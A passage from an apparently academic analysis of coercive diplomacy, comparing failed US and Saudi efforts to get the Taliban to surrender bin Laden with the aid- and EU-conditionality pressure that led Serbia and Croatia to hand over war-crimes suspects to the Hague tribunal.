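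It is unclear how much Omar knew about bin Laden's plans. In *Separating the Taliban from al-Qaeda*, Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn (2011) argue that the two groups were much less close than Americans assumed. Both writers lived in southern Afghanistan, and Reason's *Bin Laden's Revenge*, discussing their later book, notes that they interviewed hundreds of Taliban officials, commanders and former militants. In their account, as summarised by Common Dreams (2011), bin Laden plotted against the United States in violation of Omar's direct orders.

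The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* cites an intelligence report that suggests the opposite. In it, bin Laden said that Omar had given him a free hand in any country and asked only that he not claim responsibility for attacks in Pakistan or Saudi Arabia. Both kinds of evidence may be biased, because the Taliban had good reason after 2001 to distance themselves from al-Qaeda, and bin Laden had reason to exaggerate his host's support. An email from July 1999, which a journalist later found on a laptop, suggests real friction. In it, two Arab militants warned bin Laden of a "crisis" with Omar and feared that the Taliban would throw them out.

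### Saudi envoys and American missiles in 1998

In April 1998 the American ambassador to the UN, Bill Richardson, visited Afghanistan, mainly to encourage talks to end the civil war. He asked the Taliban to expel bin Laden. They replied that they did not know where he was and that he was no threat to the United States.

The CIA meanwhile planned to have Afghan tribesmen seize bin Laden at his compound near Kandahar. Its officers put the chance of success at 30 to 40 percent. The agency's leaders cancelled the operation at the end of May and turned to Saudi Arabia instead. Crown Prince Abdullah promised George Tenet, the CIA director, that he would secretly press the Taliban to expel bin Laden so that the United States or another country could try him. A New York grand jury secretly indicted bin Laden on 10 June, so he now faced charges in an American court, which he had not when he left Sudan.

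Prince Turki al-Faisal, the Saudi intelligence chief, met Omar that summer. According to the 9/11 Commission, he apparently mixed incentives with threats and got a promise that the Taliban would expel bin Laden. Turki later recalled that Omar had asked for a joint commission of Saudi and Afghan religious scholars to arrange the expulsion. This could have helped Omar save face, since he could have said he was obeying Muslim scholars rather than the Americans.

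On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, killing 224 people. On 20 August the United States fired cruise missiles at camps near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, and at a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. The missiles killed 20 to 30 people in the camps but probably missed bin Laden by a few hours.

Omar said publicly the next day that he would keep protecting bin Laden, CBS News reports. On 22 August he spoke by telephone to Michael Malinowski, a mid-level State Department official, in his only known conversation with an American official. Omar advised President Clinton to resign, said the strikes would spread bin Laden's message, and asked for proof that bin Laden was behind the bombings. But Omar was willing to discuss bin Laden's presence, and Malinowski noted that he was not at all threatening. In Islamabad, Taliban delegates asked the American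 ambassador what would happen to bin Laden if they sent him to Saudi Arabia.

Turki returned in September, this time with Pakistan's intelligence chief, according to Dawn. When Turki asked Omar to keep his promise, Omar refused, and the two men shouted at each other. Saudi Arabia then suspended diplomatic relations with the Taliban.

The missile strikes may explain why Omar changed his mind. Elias writes that the Taliban hardened their position after the strikes and that two of their clerics issued a ruling requiring Muslims to protect bin Laden. By December the American embassy in Islamabad was reporting that Omar had moved towards pan-Islamism and might be falling under bin Laden's influence, according to the National Security Archive (2009). But most accounts of Omar's promise come from the Saudi side, and Omar may have meant it less firmly than Turki understood.

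The United States also did little to make further attacks seem likely. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, wanted repeated strikes, partly because he thought they might persuade the Taliban to hand over bin Laden. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought the camps were too primitive to be worth expensive missiles, and Clinton worried that another miss would make bin Laden more popular. American diplomats kept warning the Taliban of military action, but the Taliban had already survived one attack. The United States also had no army on Afghanistan's border, as Turkey had on Syria's.

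### The argument over evidence

On 23 August the State Department sent the Taliban an outline of its case against bin Laden. The Taliban called it too general and set a deadline of 20 November for submitting evidence to their Supreme Court. The court then announced that there was too little evidence to implicate him. Muttawakil told the Americans that the court had not received their video evidence because it contained "nothing new".

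Asking for evidence is normal in extradition. In the spring of 1998, even Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, worried that the hard evidence was thin and that an American jury might acquit bin Laden. The embassy bombings gave prosecutors a much better case, and they made charges public that November. But the Taliban court ruled without seeing the video, so it does not seem to have tried very hard to examine the evidence.

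Muttawakil apparently did not think the ruling settled much either. In late November he told Alan Eastham, an American diplomat in Islamabad, that Kandahar, meaning Omar, did not regard the matter as resolved. He asked for a new proposal and said the Taliban had given the Saudis an "authentic proposal" that only Saudi pride had blocked. According to a CNN report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *U.S and Taliban Negotiated over Bin Laden in 1998*, Taliban officials discussed killing bin Laden as well as expelling him. By 19 December, after talking to Omar, Muttawakil was again insisting that bin Laden was innocent.

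In October 1998 a Pakistani official told the American ambassador that the Taliban wanted to be rid of bin Laden, and recommended that the United States pay them a large sum for him. Two senior State Department officials later suggested asking the Saudis to offer $250 million, at least twelve times what bin Laden was probably paying the Taliban each year. Clarke objected to helping such a regime get a huge grant, and the idea went no further, so it is not known how Omar would have responded.

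### Sanctions on a government that few recognised

In July 1999 Clinton froze the Taliban's property in the United States and banned Americans from dealing with them. The order treated them much like a state sponsor of terrorism but did not call them a state, because that would have implied recognising their government.

The Security Council followed on 15 October with resolution 1267, adopted unanimously under Chapter VII. Kanetake (2016) points out in *United Nations Security Council 1267 on Measures Against the Taliban* that the Council "demands" that the Taliban act, but "decides" what member states must do. The government that the Taliban had driven out of Kabul still held Afghanistan's seat at the UN, and its ambassador supported the sanctions.

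The Council tightened the sanctions in December 2000 with resolution 1333. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Malaysia abstained. The table compares the two resolutions.

| Clause | Resolution 1267 (1999) | Resolution 1333 (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Main demands | Turn over bin Laden; stop sheltering and training terrorists | The same, and close the training camps |
| Flights | Stop Taliban aircraft from taking off or landing abroad | Also stop other flights to and from Taliban territory, except approved humanitarian ones |
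| Money | Freeze Taliban funds | Also freeze the funds of bin Laden and his associates |
| Arms | No measure | Stop supplying weapons, military training and advisers to the Taliban's side |
| Offices abroad | No measure | Close those of the Taliban and of Ariana, the Afghan airline |
| Heroin | No measure | Stop supplying acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make it, to Taliban territory |
| End of sanctions | When the Secretary-General reports that the Taliban have turned over bin Laden | After twelve months, unless the Council renews them |

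Under the second paragraph of resolution 1267, the Taliban could deliver bin Laden to a country that had indicted him, to one that would send him on to such a country, or to one where he would be "arrested and effectively brought to justice". The third option allowed a trial outside the United States. Libya had spent more than six years trying to get Britain and the United States to accept a neutral venue, but the Taliban had that possibility from the start.

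The terms for ending the sanctions were also better than Libya's. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1267 (1999)* committed the Council to ending the measures once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had turned over bin Laden. Libya had feared that the United States would veto the lifting of sanctions even after it complied. However, American sanctions on the Taliban would have remained until Washington chose to end them, and the Council also wanted the Taliban to close the camps.

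The sanctions took effect on 14 November 1999 but had few targets. Ariana flew to only one foreign country, the United Arab Emirates, and had to end those flights. Afghan banks closed their branches in Pakistan. The Council's sanctions committee published its list of banned aircraft five weeks after the ban began. It did not name the funds to freeze, including those of the central bank and Omar, until April 2000. It also exempted flights for pilgrims to Mecca, an exemption that Libya had needed to fight for.

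Before the sanctions took effect, Omar reshuffled his cabinet and hinted that bin Laden might leave. For a few weeks American officials thought the threat of sanctions was working, and Clarke's group at the White House discussed whether the Taliban were looking for a face-saving way out. But at the end of 1999 the Taliban's council of ministers voted unanimously to stand by bin Laden.

Resolution 1333 was a more serious threat because its arms embargo applied only to the Taliban. The Northern Alliance could still buy weapons, and Russia, which had worked with the United States on the resolution, was already helping it. The United States aimed to hurt the Taliban on the battlefield and to make it illegal for Pakistan to send them arms and advisers.

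But an embargo on one side of a civil war also looks like an attempt to help the other side win. In September 2000 the American ambassador in Islamabad, William Milam, told a Taliban official that the United States was not trying to destroy the Taliban. Three months later, the embargo gave Omar good reason to doubt this. If he thought the pressure would continue whether or not he gave up bin Laden, the loss he could avoid by complying (S) was smaller than the embargo suggests.

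The Council was slow to check whether anyone obeyed the sanctions. At first its committee depended mainly on what governments reported, so Pakistan, the Taliban's main supplier, was largely responsible for reporting on itself. In resolution 1333 the Council asked experts to recommend a monitoring system, but it did not ask the Secretary-General to set one up until 30 July 2001, in resolution 1363, six weeks before the 11 September attacks. The plan was for up to five experts in New York and up to fifteen people in the countries bordering Afghanistan.

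### What the sanctions did to Afghans

UN officials disagreed about the harm the sanctions did to Afghans. In August 2000 the UN's humanitarian office reported that resolution 1267 was having a "tangible negative effect" on the population, according to Global Policy Forum. The same office said in a draft report that no poor country had ever faced sanctions like these. The Security Council still added further sanctions four months later, in resolution 1333.

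Later UN reports were much less critical of the sanctions. Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, warned that conditions were getting worse but said the sanctions were not to blame. Another report attributed most of the suffering to civil war, human rights abuses and three years of drought, and treated the sanctions as a secondary cause.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The measures did not ban ordinary trade or food imports, and three years of harvests ruined by drought will do far more damage than the loss of one airline's foreign flights. But people with almost nothing can suffer badly from a small additional loss. The UN secretariat may also have been more cautious about blaming the sanctions because the UN's own Security Council had imposed them.

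The harm to Afghans gave Omar no strong reason to comply, because he did not need their votes and did not much care about commerce with other countries.

### What the Taliban offered instead

In October 1999, the month the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1267, the Taliban suggested that a panel of Islamic scholars try bin Laden, or that the UN or the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, an association of Muslim states, monitor him in Afghanistan. In February 2001 they hinted to the new Bush administration that they might trade him for American recognition. One of their representatives said they wished the missiles the US fired in 1998 had hit him.

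The Taliban made further offers after 11 September 2001. On 20 September an assembly of clerics in Kabul recommended that Omar persuade bin Laden to leave at a time of his own choosing. That evening President George W. Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over every al-Qaeda leader in Afghanistan, close the camps and let Americans inspect them, and said the demands were not negotiable. The Taliban rejected the ultimatum.

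On 7 October, hours before the bombing began, the Taliban's ambassador in Pakistan offered to detain bin Laden and try him under Islamic law if the United States provided evidence. A week later the deputy prime minister, Abdul Kabir, said that if the bombing stopped and the Americans supplied proof, the Taliban could send him to a third country that would never yield to American pressure. Bush replied that there was nothing to discuss because bin Laden was guilty.

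| Offer | What it had in common with the Lockerbie trial | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan court, 1998 and 2001 | Very little; it resembled Libya's offer to try its suspects at home | Independent judges and a transfer abroad |
| Panel of Islamic scholars, 1999 | Perhaps some judges from other countries | An agreed place, an agreed law and a way to enforce the verdict |
| Foreign monitoring, 1999 | A role for an international body | Any trial |
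| Exchange for recognition, 2001 | A reward for handing him over | A court |
| Voluntary departure, 2001 | Nothing; it resembled his expulsion from Sudan | A trial and a known destination |
| Third country, 2001 | A venue outside both countries | An agreed country and court |

The United States had good reasons to refuse most of these offers. An Afghan court had already cleared bin Laden, and foreign monitors could not have tried him. Neither an Afghan trial nor foreign monitoring would have satisfied resolution 1267. After 11 September Washington also wanted to destroy all of al-Qaeda, and a long negotiation would have given its members time to scatter or attack again.

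The Taliban's proposals for a panel of scholars and a third country deserved more attention. A panel that sat in a country such as Saudi Arabia and had the power to imprison bin Laden might have met the Security Council's demand. But the Lockerbie trial at Camp Zeist used judges from Scotland, where the bombing happened, and Scottish law. The Taliban never agreed to a similar arrangement. They also insisted on a third country immune to American pressure, which ruled out most of the governments Washington would have trusted.

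The Taliban lost Kabul in November 2001 and Kandahar in December. Bin Laden escaped to Pakistan, where American troops killed him in 2011. The coercion failed by Art's standard, because it ended in a full-scale war.

### Omar's convictions, Pakistan's help and the missing bargain

The 9/11 Commission attributes the refusal mainly to Omar himself. It found that outside pressure had no visible effect on him, that his tie to bin Laden was deep and personal, and that he had executed at least one subordinate who opposed his policy. When he quarrelled with Turki, he also accepted damage to his relations with Saudi Arabia, one of only three states that recognised his government, which is hard to explain if he was merely waiting for a better offer.

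Still, religion and custom cannot fully explain the refusal. Omar apparently promised to expel bin Laden in the summer of 1998, and his envoys asked how the Saudis would treat bin Laden and later hinted at a deal over recognition. They probably would not have discussed terms if they had considered protecting him an absolute duty. The envoys may have been speaking mainly for themselves, though. According to Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn, one faction was pushing hard to force bin Laden out, but it weakened when its leader, Mullah Mohammed Rabbani, died in April 2001. Omar still valued bin Laden as a link to the wider Muslim world.

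Pakistan made it much easier for Omar to refuse. It wanted a friendly government in Afghanistan in case of war with India, and its military intelligence service was the Taliban's main patron. *The Taliban File* (Gandhi, 2003) includes a cable in which a source described Pakistani cash, supplies and military advisers, and said Pakistanis even drafted the Taliban's letters. Pakistani officials denied giving military aid. But the army chief, Jehangir Karamat, called the Taliban a millstone around Pakistan's neck as early as 1996, so Pakistan did not fully control them.

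Clinton urged Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in June 1999 to pressure the Taliban by using Pakistan's control over their oil supplies and over Afghan imports through the port of Karachi. Sharif proposed instead that Pakistani commandos capture bin Laden, and the Americans agreed to help train them. The plan ended when General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October, three days before the Security Council adopted resolution 1267. The 9/11 Commission found that resolution 1333 did not stop Pakistani military aid to the Taliban.

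The United States had little left to threaten Pakistan with. Congress had already imposed sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which also prevented Clinton from offering much in return for help. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, feared that further sanctions would bankrupt a nuclear-armed country with many Islamic radicals. According to the Deccan Herald, Pakistani officials told American diplomats that bin Laden was a problem between the United States and the Taliban.

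A real Pakistani embargo would probably have hurt the Taliban more than anything the UN did, but it is less clear that Omar would have given way. Pakistan's intelligence chief was present when Omar rejected Turki's request in September 1998. After 11 September 2001, Musharraf sided with the United States and sent envoys to Kandahar, and Omar refused again even though an invasion was coming. Some people doubt that the envoys pressed him hard, and a loss of supplies would have had only three weeks to take effect.

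The third explanation is that nobody seriously tried a more flexible formula. Muttawakil asked for a new proposal in November 1998, but the cables that Elias summarises describe no American plan for a court in another Muslim country. The United States also offered no definite reward. Milam told the Taliban in September 2000 that the two sides could have "a different kind of relationship" once they had settled the matter of bin Laden. The Taliban could reasonably have wondered what that meant, since the United States also objected to their treatment of women and to the opium trade. In the decision rule, both the reward, B, and the chance of receiving it, r, were low.

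But years of negotiation over bin Laden would have been far more dangerous than the years spent arguing over where to try the Lockerbie suspects because, unlike them, he was planning new attacks. Negotiation would also have needed a mediator whom Omar trusted, and by the end of September 1998 Omar had quarrelled with the Saudis.

The best chance for a bargain was probably in the summer of 1998, when Omar promised a Muslim government that he would act and apparently asked for scholars to help him keep his word. After the missile strikes and the quarrel with Turki, his own attachment to bin Laden seems to best explain his refusal, and Pakistan's help limited the consequences of refusing. Better terms might have strengthened the Taliban officials who wanted bin Laden gone, but Omar made the decision, and no one knows of any terms he would have accepted after September 1998.

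## Aid, EU membership and the Balkan war-crimes suspects, 1996–2011

Croatia and Serbia stood to gain American aid and progress towards membership of the European Union by giving up their war-crimes suspects. These gains were much clearer to them than any the Taliban could expect for giving up bin Laden, for whom the United States never made a definite offer. By the end of July 2011, nobody whom the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had charged with war crimes was still at large.

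The charges came from the wars that followed Yugoslavia's break-up in 1991. Slobodan Milošević was president of Serbia and then of the remaining Yugoslavia, made up of Serbia and Montenegro. Radovan Karadžić and General Ratko Mladić led the Bosnian Serbs, whose forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Croatian general Ante Gotovina faced charges over the killing of Serb civilians during and after an offensive that August.

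### A court without police

The Security Council set up the tribunal in The Hague in 1993, under Chapter VII. Article 29 of its statute obliged states to carry out its orders to arrest and surrender suspects. The tribunal also had priority over national courts, so a government could not refuse to surrender a suspect by offering to hold the trial itself, as Libya had done over Lockerbie.

But the tribunal had no police. Peskin points out in *International Justice in Rwanda and the Balkans* that it had to persuade and bargain with the governments whose own people it wanted to try. NATO troops in Bosnia began arresting suspects there in 1997 but had no authority to do so in Serbia or Croatia.

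When Milošević signed the Dayton agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, he accepted a duty to cooperate with the war-crimes tribunal in The Hague. The UN then lifted its economic sanctions on Yugoslavia, although he had not handed over any suspects. *Coercion, Norms and Atrocity* (Lamont, 2008) describes the only two transfers that followed under Milošević's rule. In 1996 Belgrade sent the tribunal two former Bosnian Serb soldiers who had told Western reporters about Srebrenica. Neither was a Yugoslav citizen, and one official explanation was that one of them was merely "on lend".

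In November 1998 the Security Council demanded that Yugoslavia carry out the tribunal's arrest orders but set no penalty for refusing. The next month the tribunal's president, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald, told the Council, "We are in your hands." The Council still took no action. When the tribunal indicted Milošević in May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, its deputy prosecutor thought nobody would ever surrender him, so preparing evidence for a trial was not a priority.

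### American aid and the stages of EU membership

From 2001, Congress made part of each year's aid to Serbia depend on the administration, in practice the Secretary of State, certifying that Serbia had met conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Conditions on U.S. Aid to Serbia* (2008) lists three: cooperating with the tribunal, ending support for separate Bosnian Serb institutions, and respecting minority rights and the rule of law. Cooperation with the tribunal was the only condition that caused much difficulty.

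The sums at risk were small, because the deadline fell well into the financial year and the law exempted humanitarian aid and programmes to promote democracy. In 2005 the United States withheld $10 million while most of that year's $73.6 million in aid continued. Under the law, the administration was also supposed to vote against international loans to Serbia if it did not certify Serbia's cooperation, but the country seems to have kept borrowing from the IMF and World Bank without difficulty.

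The European Union had far more to offer, and offered it in stages. A Balkan state first negotiated a Stabilisation and Association Agreement, which covered trade and political ties. It could then become a candidate, open membership talks, complete them and join. The EU made full cooperation with the tribunal a political condition for advancing, and every member government had to agree to the main steps.

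The governments relied heavily on reports from the tribunal's chief prosecutor (Carla Del Ponte from 1999 to 2007). This gave the prosecutor, who had no police force, considerable influence over whether a country could advance. But the governments made the final decision, and *War crimes, conditionality and EU integration in the Western Balkans* (Batt, Dimitrijevic and colleagues, 2009) notes that each judged compliance by its own standards and priorities.

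The need for unanimity made the condition easier to maintain than the sanctions on Libya, which weakened whenever a government stopped enforcing them. A single EU member could block a candidate's progress even if all the others had tired of the dispute. This kept q, the chance that the pressure would hold, fairly high in the decision rule.

### Milošević and the donors' conference

Milošević lost power in October 2000. His successor as Yugoslav president, Vojislav Koštunica, was a nationalist who disliked the tribunal, and as late as March 2001 he vowed that Milošević would never go there, according to PBS NewsHour (2001). Serbia's prime minister, Zoran Đinđić, was more willing to deal with the tribunal.

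Congress had set 31 March 2001 as the cut-off for about $100 million in aid, of which roughly half remained unpaid. Serbian police arrested Milošević on 1 April, and Secretary of State Colin Powell certified Serbia's cooperation the next day. Human Rights Watch (2001) called the certification premature, because an arrest at home was not cooperation with the tribunal. The Serbian authorities had charged Milošević with abusing his office and misappropriating state funds, and had said nothing about war crimes.

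But Powell also warned that the United States would support an international donors' conference only if Milošević was handed over to The Hague. This gave Serbia a new reason to comply just as it secured the first reward, whereas Turkey's water guarantee had given Syria no such reason.

The donors were to meet in Brussels on 29 June. On 23 June the Yugoslav government issued a decree on cooperation, which Human Rights Watch thought had loopholes that could obstruct justice. On 27 June the United States agreed to attend the conference. Koštunica had by then described surrendering Milošević as the lesser of two evils, according to RFE/RL (2001). On 28 June the federal constitutional court suspended the decree, but Đinđić's government flew Milošević out that evening. Lamont notes that under Yugoslav law only the federal government could decide on extradition.

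The next day donors pledged $1.28 billion for 2001, slightly more than the $1.25 billion that the EU, the World Bank and Yugoslavia had said was needed (Agence Europe, *International community pledges $1.28 billion for Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, 2001). The European Commission promised $445 million of this, the United States $182 million and the World Bank $150 million (The Irish Times, *International community gives pledge of $777m*). The Yugoslav prime minister, Zoran Žižić, resigned in protest.

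The International Crisis Group's *Milosevic in The Hague* (2001) says that the donors' conference determined the timing of the transfer. The conference also gave Đinđić a way to defend his decision without having to persuade Serbs that Milošević was guilty. RFE/RL reported that he warned them donors might suspend their pledges indefinitely and humiliate the country. This argument was probably easier to win in 2001, but it encouraged people to see the transfer as a sale. Opponents at home described it that way, and Russia called it a sell-out.

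### The murder of Zoran Đinđić

Milošević's security services largely survived his fall. Some of their officers had fought in Croatia and Bosnia or run paramilitary units there, and several had become close to criminal gangs. In November 2001 a special police unit known as the Red Berets blocked a main road in Belgrade to protest against the arrest of suspects for the tribunal. The mutiny ended after the government replaced the heads of state security.

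Washington suspended aid again in March 2002, and in April the Yugoslav parliament passed a law to speed up transfers. Vlajko Stojiljković, a former interior minister whom the tribunal had indicted, shot himself on the parliament steps in protest. Six other suspects gave themselves up within weeks, and Powell issued that year's certificate on 21 May. Human Rights Watch (2002) complained that Belgrade was still withholding documents needed to try the people it had surrendered. Those documents might have incriminated officials still in Serbia.

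On 12 March 2003 a sniper, the deputy commander of the Red Berets, killed Đinđić outside his office. According to the Congressional Research Service, investigators found that organised-crime figures were behind the murder and reportedly feared prosecution for war crimes and other offences. Đinđić was also preparing a crackdown on organised crime, so the plotters might have killed him even without pressure from The Hague. Still, cooperating with the tribunal had made him dangerous enemies. The decision rule treats the host's loss from yielding, L, mainly as embarrassment, but Đinđić also had to consider that he might be killed.

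At first the murder weakened the people who had been protecting suspects. The government declared a state of emergency, disbanded the Red Berets and arrested thousands of people. By the end of June Serbia had sent four more suspects to The Hague, including Milošević's former intelligence chief, Jovica Stanišić. But the reformers quarrelled and lost support. The ultranationalist Radical Party won the most seats in the December election, and Koštunica became prime minister of Serbia in March 2004.

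### Deadlines and "voluntary" surrenders

The Congressional Research Service describes a yearly pattern in which Serbia handed over several suspects around the American deadline, received certification and then slowed down. The table shows how closely each year fits this pattern.

| Aid year | Deadline | Serbian action | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 31 March | Arrested Milošević on 1 April | Certified on 2 April |
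| 2002 | March | Six suspects surrendered in April and May | Certified on 21 May |
| 2003 | 15 June | Transferred four suspects in May and June | Certified on 15 June |
| 2004 | 31 March | Too little cooperation | Suspended $16 million |
| 2005 | 31 May | Transferred 14 suspects in the first half of the year | Withheld $10 million in January; released it on 9 June |
| 2006 | 31 May | Did not deliver Mladić | Suspended $7 million |
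| 2007 | Terms carried over from 2006 | Two more suspects reached The Hague in June | Certified on 3 July and released $6 million |

Koštunica had said that extraditing Serbian commanders was politically impossible. Early in 2005, after the EU's enlargement commissioner, Olli Rehn, linked talks on an association agreement to cooperation with the tribunal, Koštunica's government began persuading suspects to surrender. According to *Another ‘Balkan Odyssey’*, 16 suspects surrendered in 12 weeks, including three generals whom the government had refused to extradite. Del Ponte counted only 14 in the first half of the year, perhaps because her figure left out some Bosnian Serbs who surrendered through Bosnia's own authorities.

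The government called these surrenders voluntary, so Koštunica could claim that he had extradited nobody, much as Libya had claimed that the Lockerbie suspects travelled of their own free will. He publicly praised one of the generals, Vladimir Lazarević, for his patriotism in deciding to go. This reduced the loss of face but also presented men accused of murdering civilians in Kosovo as patriots making a sacrifice for their country.

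In return, Washington released its $10 million in June, and Serbia and Montenegro began talks on an association agreement with the EU that October. Offering such rewards worked less well when suspects refused to surrender, because the government then had to send police after men whom parts of the security services were protecting.

### Croatia's membership talks and Ante Gotovina

Croatia had surrendered some suspects in 1996 and 1997 under American threats. In 2002 the tribunal indicted Janko Bobetko, a retired chief of staff, and the government of Ivica Račan refused even to give him the indictment. Britain suspended ratification of Croatia's association agreement. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, nevertheless backed Croatia's application to join the EU without mentioning Bobetko. Bobetko died at home in April 2003.

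Lamont blames the refusal partly on these mixed signals from Europe. He adds that the United States was then pressing Croatia to sign an agreement never to send Americans to the new International Criminal Court and threatening to cut military aid if it refused. The EU told Croatia not to sign. Croatian officials could reasonably conclude that powerful states treated international courts as optional.

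Gotovina had been in hiding since his indictment in 2001. In December 2004 EU leaders agreed to open membership talks with Croatia on 17 March 2005 if it was cooperating fully by then. On 16 March, EU ministers postponed the talks "in the absence of a common agreement", in the words of the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Croatia* (2005). The Irish Times' *Croatia talks blocked in row over general* says that eight governments had wanted to begin immediately, and that the EU had never before blocked a candidate's talks over human rights or the rule of law. Beatty and Spinant report that a letter from Del Ponte about Croatian obstruction was instrumental in the decision.

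Croatian intelligence officers then began watching Gotovina's relatives, and found him by monitoring his communications with his wife. Ivo Sanader, who had replaced Račan, ordered the search because he wanted EU membership. According to DW, Del Ponte suspected that Sanader did not know everything his officers knew.

On 3 October 2005 Del Ponte reported that Croatia was cooperating fully and that she expected Gotovina's transfer soon if Croatia kept up its efforts. The ministers opened membership talks with Croatia that night, although Gotovina was still free. Turkey's membership talks, which Austria had been holding up, began the same night. Austria was one of Croatia's strongest supporters, and many people suspected a trade, though the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, had denied in March that the two candidacies were linked.

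The Council of the European Union kept its influence over Croatia by requiring full cooperation with the tribunal throughout the membership talks, and said that any lapse would affect their progress. Spanish police arrested Gotovina in Tenerife on 7 December. The tribunal convicted him in April 2011, but its appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two in 2012, and large crowds welcomed him home. Croatia joined the EU in 2013.

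### Serbia, Karadžić and Mladić

Mladić was harder to get. In January 2006 the Serbian government admitted that he had drawn an army pension until November 2005. Koštunica guaranteed Del Ponte that he would soon resolve the matter, and because of this the European Commission continued the association talks for a time, as the Serbian government reported.

On 3 May, with Mladić still free, the Commission suspended talks with Serbia on an association agreement, according to DW's *EU Suspends Talks on Closer Ties With Serbia* (2006). Serbia was at a much earlier stage on the path to membership than Croatia had been when the EU postponed Croatia's talks. The Irish Times' *EU calls off Serbia talks as Mladic stays free* reports that Rehn said the issue was also whether the government controlled the armed forces. Miroljub Labus, the deputy prime minister, resigned in protest at his own government,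 saying the security services had looked for Mladić everywhere except where he was hiding.

It is unclear how much of the failure was Koštunica's choice. He was a nationalist who cared more about keeping Kosovo than joining the EU, but he may also have been unable to rely on the people who would have to make the arrest. Lamont stresses another difference from Croatia, where the main parties agreed on joining the EU. In Serbia the Radicals preferred closer ties with Russia, so a government did not necessarily lose votes when its progress towards EU membership stalled.

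Western governments then softened their terms. In November 2006 the United States dropped its insistence on Mladić's transfer and supported Serbia's entry into NATO's Partnership for Peace, a cooperation programme that can lead to membership. Observers thought Washington wanted to help pro-Western parties in the January 2007 election, but those parties' share of the vote barely improved. In June 2007 the EU moved to resume talks after the arrest of Zdravko Tolimir, one of Mladić's generals. According to DW's *EU-Serbian Relations*, he was arrested on the border between Serbia and the Serb part of Bosnia. That location suited Koštunica, since Serbia could take credit for helping without formally extraditing a Serb general.

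From February 2008 the United States and most EU countries recognised Kosovo's independence, and the Congressional Research Service had warned that Serbian cooperation might stop as a result. The EU made its next concession on 29 April, when it signed the association agreement with Serbia twelve days before a parliamentary election, but the Netherlands insisted that the agreement should not take effect until Serbia cooperated fully. The parties around the pro-EU president, Boris Tadić, did well and formed a government on 7 July.

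Ten days later the new government replaced the head of the intelligence service. On 21 July the authorities announced that they had arrested Karadžić, who had been living in Belgrade under a false name and practising alternative medicine. The timing strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the service's previous leaders had known where he was or had not tried hard to find out.

The Netherlands still held out for Mladić and Goran Hadžić, who had led the Serbs in Croatia. Batt and colleagues report that other member states tacitly supported the Dutch. Many Serbs thought this unfair because Croatia had opened membership talks while Gotovina was free. Woehrel's *Serbia* (August 2009) still described the remaining fugitives as an obstacle to the country's progress. Serbian police arrested Mladić at a relative's house on 26 May 2011, while the EU was considering Serbia's application for candidate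 status. They caught Hadžić in July, and Serbia became a candidate in March 2012.

### How much conditionality achieved

The tribunal indicted 161 people, but some died before they could be tried, as Bobetko and Stojiljković did, and prosecutors withdrew the charges against others. NATO troops arrested some of the rest in Bosnia, so conditionality cannot be credited with delivering everyone indicted. Del Ponte estimated in 2007 that EU conditionality accounted for 90 percent of the suspects in the tribunal's custody. She was urging the EU to keep the condition in place at the time, so her figure is best treated as an advocate's estimate.

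The clustering of transfers around deadlines is better evidence, although a government that expected to surrender someone eventually might wait until it could get something in return. In that case, the deadline would affect when suspects were surrendered but not how many. The transfer of the three generals in 2005 is harder to explain this way, because Koštunica had earlier refused to extradite them. Croatia's search for Gotovina also became much more serious after the EU postponed the talks. Conditionality probably increased the number of surrenders as well as affecting their timing, but nobody can say by how much.

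Critics have a stronger case about what the transfers meant to people at home. The Wilson Center's *Hijacked Justice* summarises the political scientist Jelena Subotić's argument that Serbia's cooperation was largely a sham and changed few minds about the crimes. *Dealing with the Past in the Balkans*, from the Helsinki Committee for Human Rights in Serbia, outlines her explanation that Balkan governments used war-crimes justice to remove rivals, get aid or join the EU. Lamont cites polls from 2003 to 2005 in which an average of only 15.6 percent of Serbians supported cooperation because they thought it was just.

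Peskin likewise denies that handing over a suspect shows that a state has accepted the tribunal's legitimacy. He adds that indictments bitterly split governing coalitions in Belgrade and Zagreb and at times set back the transition to democracy. Aid conditions worsened some of these quarrels, though corruption scandals and personal ambition also divided Serbia's reformers.

The seriousness of this objection depends on the condition's purpose. If the aim was to bring suspects before judges, a government could meet it even if it acted only for money. But the EU also hoped to promote reconciliation, and rewarding transfers did little for that, because politicians could send suspects away while still calling them heroes. Kostovicova, in *Sitting on the fence*, gives the policy somewhat more credit, saying that it at least provided a focus for public debate about justice and responsibility.

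Petrić (2016), in *EU Pre-accession Political Requirements for Western Balkans*, calls both the application of the condition and compliance with it inconsistent. By softening the condition, the EU showed Serbia that partial cooperation earned partial rewards, which may have encouraged it to hold back its most valuable suspects. But a completely rigid policy might have helped the nationalists win in 2008 and left Karadžić in Belgrade. The concessions that worked best, to Croatia in 2005 and to Serbia in 2008, left valuable rewards still to be earned and came when the government had reason to complete its cooperation. In 2006 the United States gave away the reward it had tied to Mladić and got little visible in return.

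### Why most hosts cannot get the same offer

Under the EU's founding treaty, only a European state may apply to join. Morocco applied in 1987 and the member states turned it down. Libya, Sudan and Afghanistan could not have become candidates, so the EU could only have offered them aid, trade or diplomatic recognition. These rewards are usually smaller than membership, and other governments can often match them.

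The offer of EU membership also works only if the host government wants to join and can accept the terms. Candidates have to hold free elections, accept independent courts and put the security services under civilian control. Sanader and Tadić could tolerate or even welcome these demands, but a ruler such as Qaddafi or Assad could have lost power by meeting them. A larger reward with the same conditions would not have made either of them more willing to comply.

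The offer of membership also has to be credible, because governments that doubt they will be admitted have less reason to take political risks. Croatia and Serbia had seen ten countries join the EU in 2004, including Slovenia, another former Yugoslav republic. But existing members cannot make the offer too often, because each new member gets a share of the EU's budget and a vote in its decisions.

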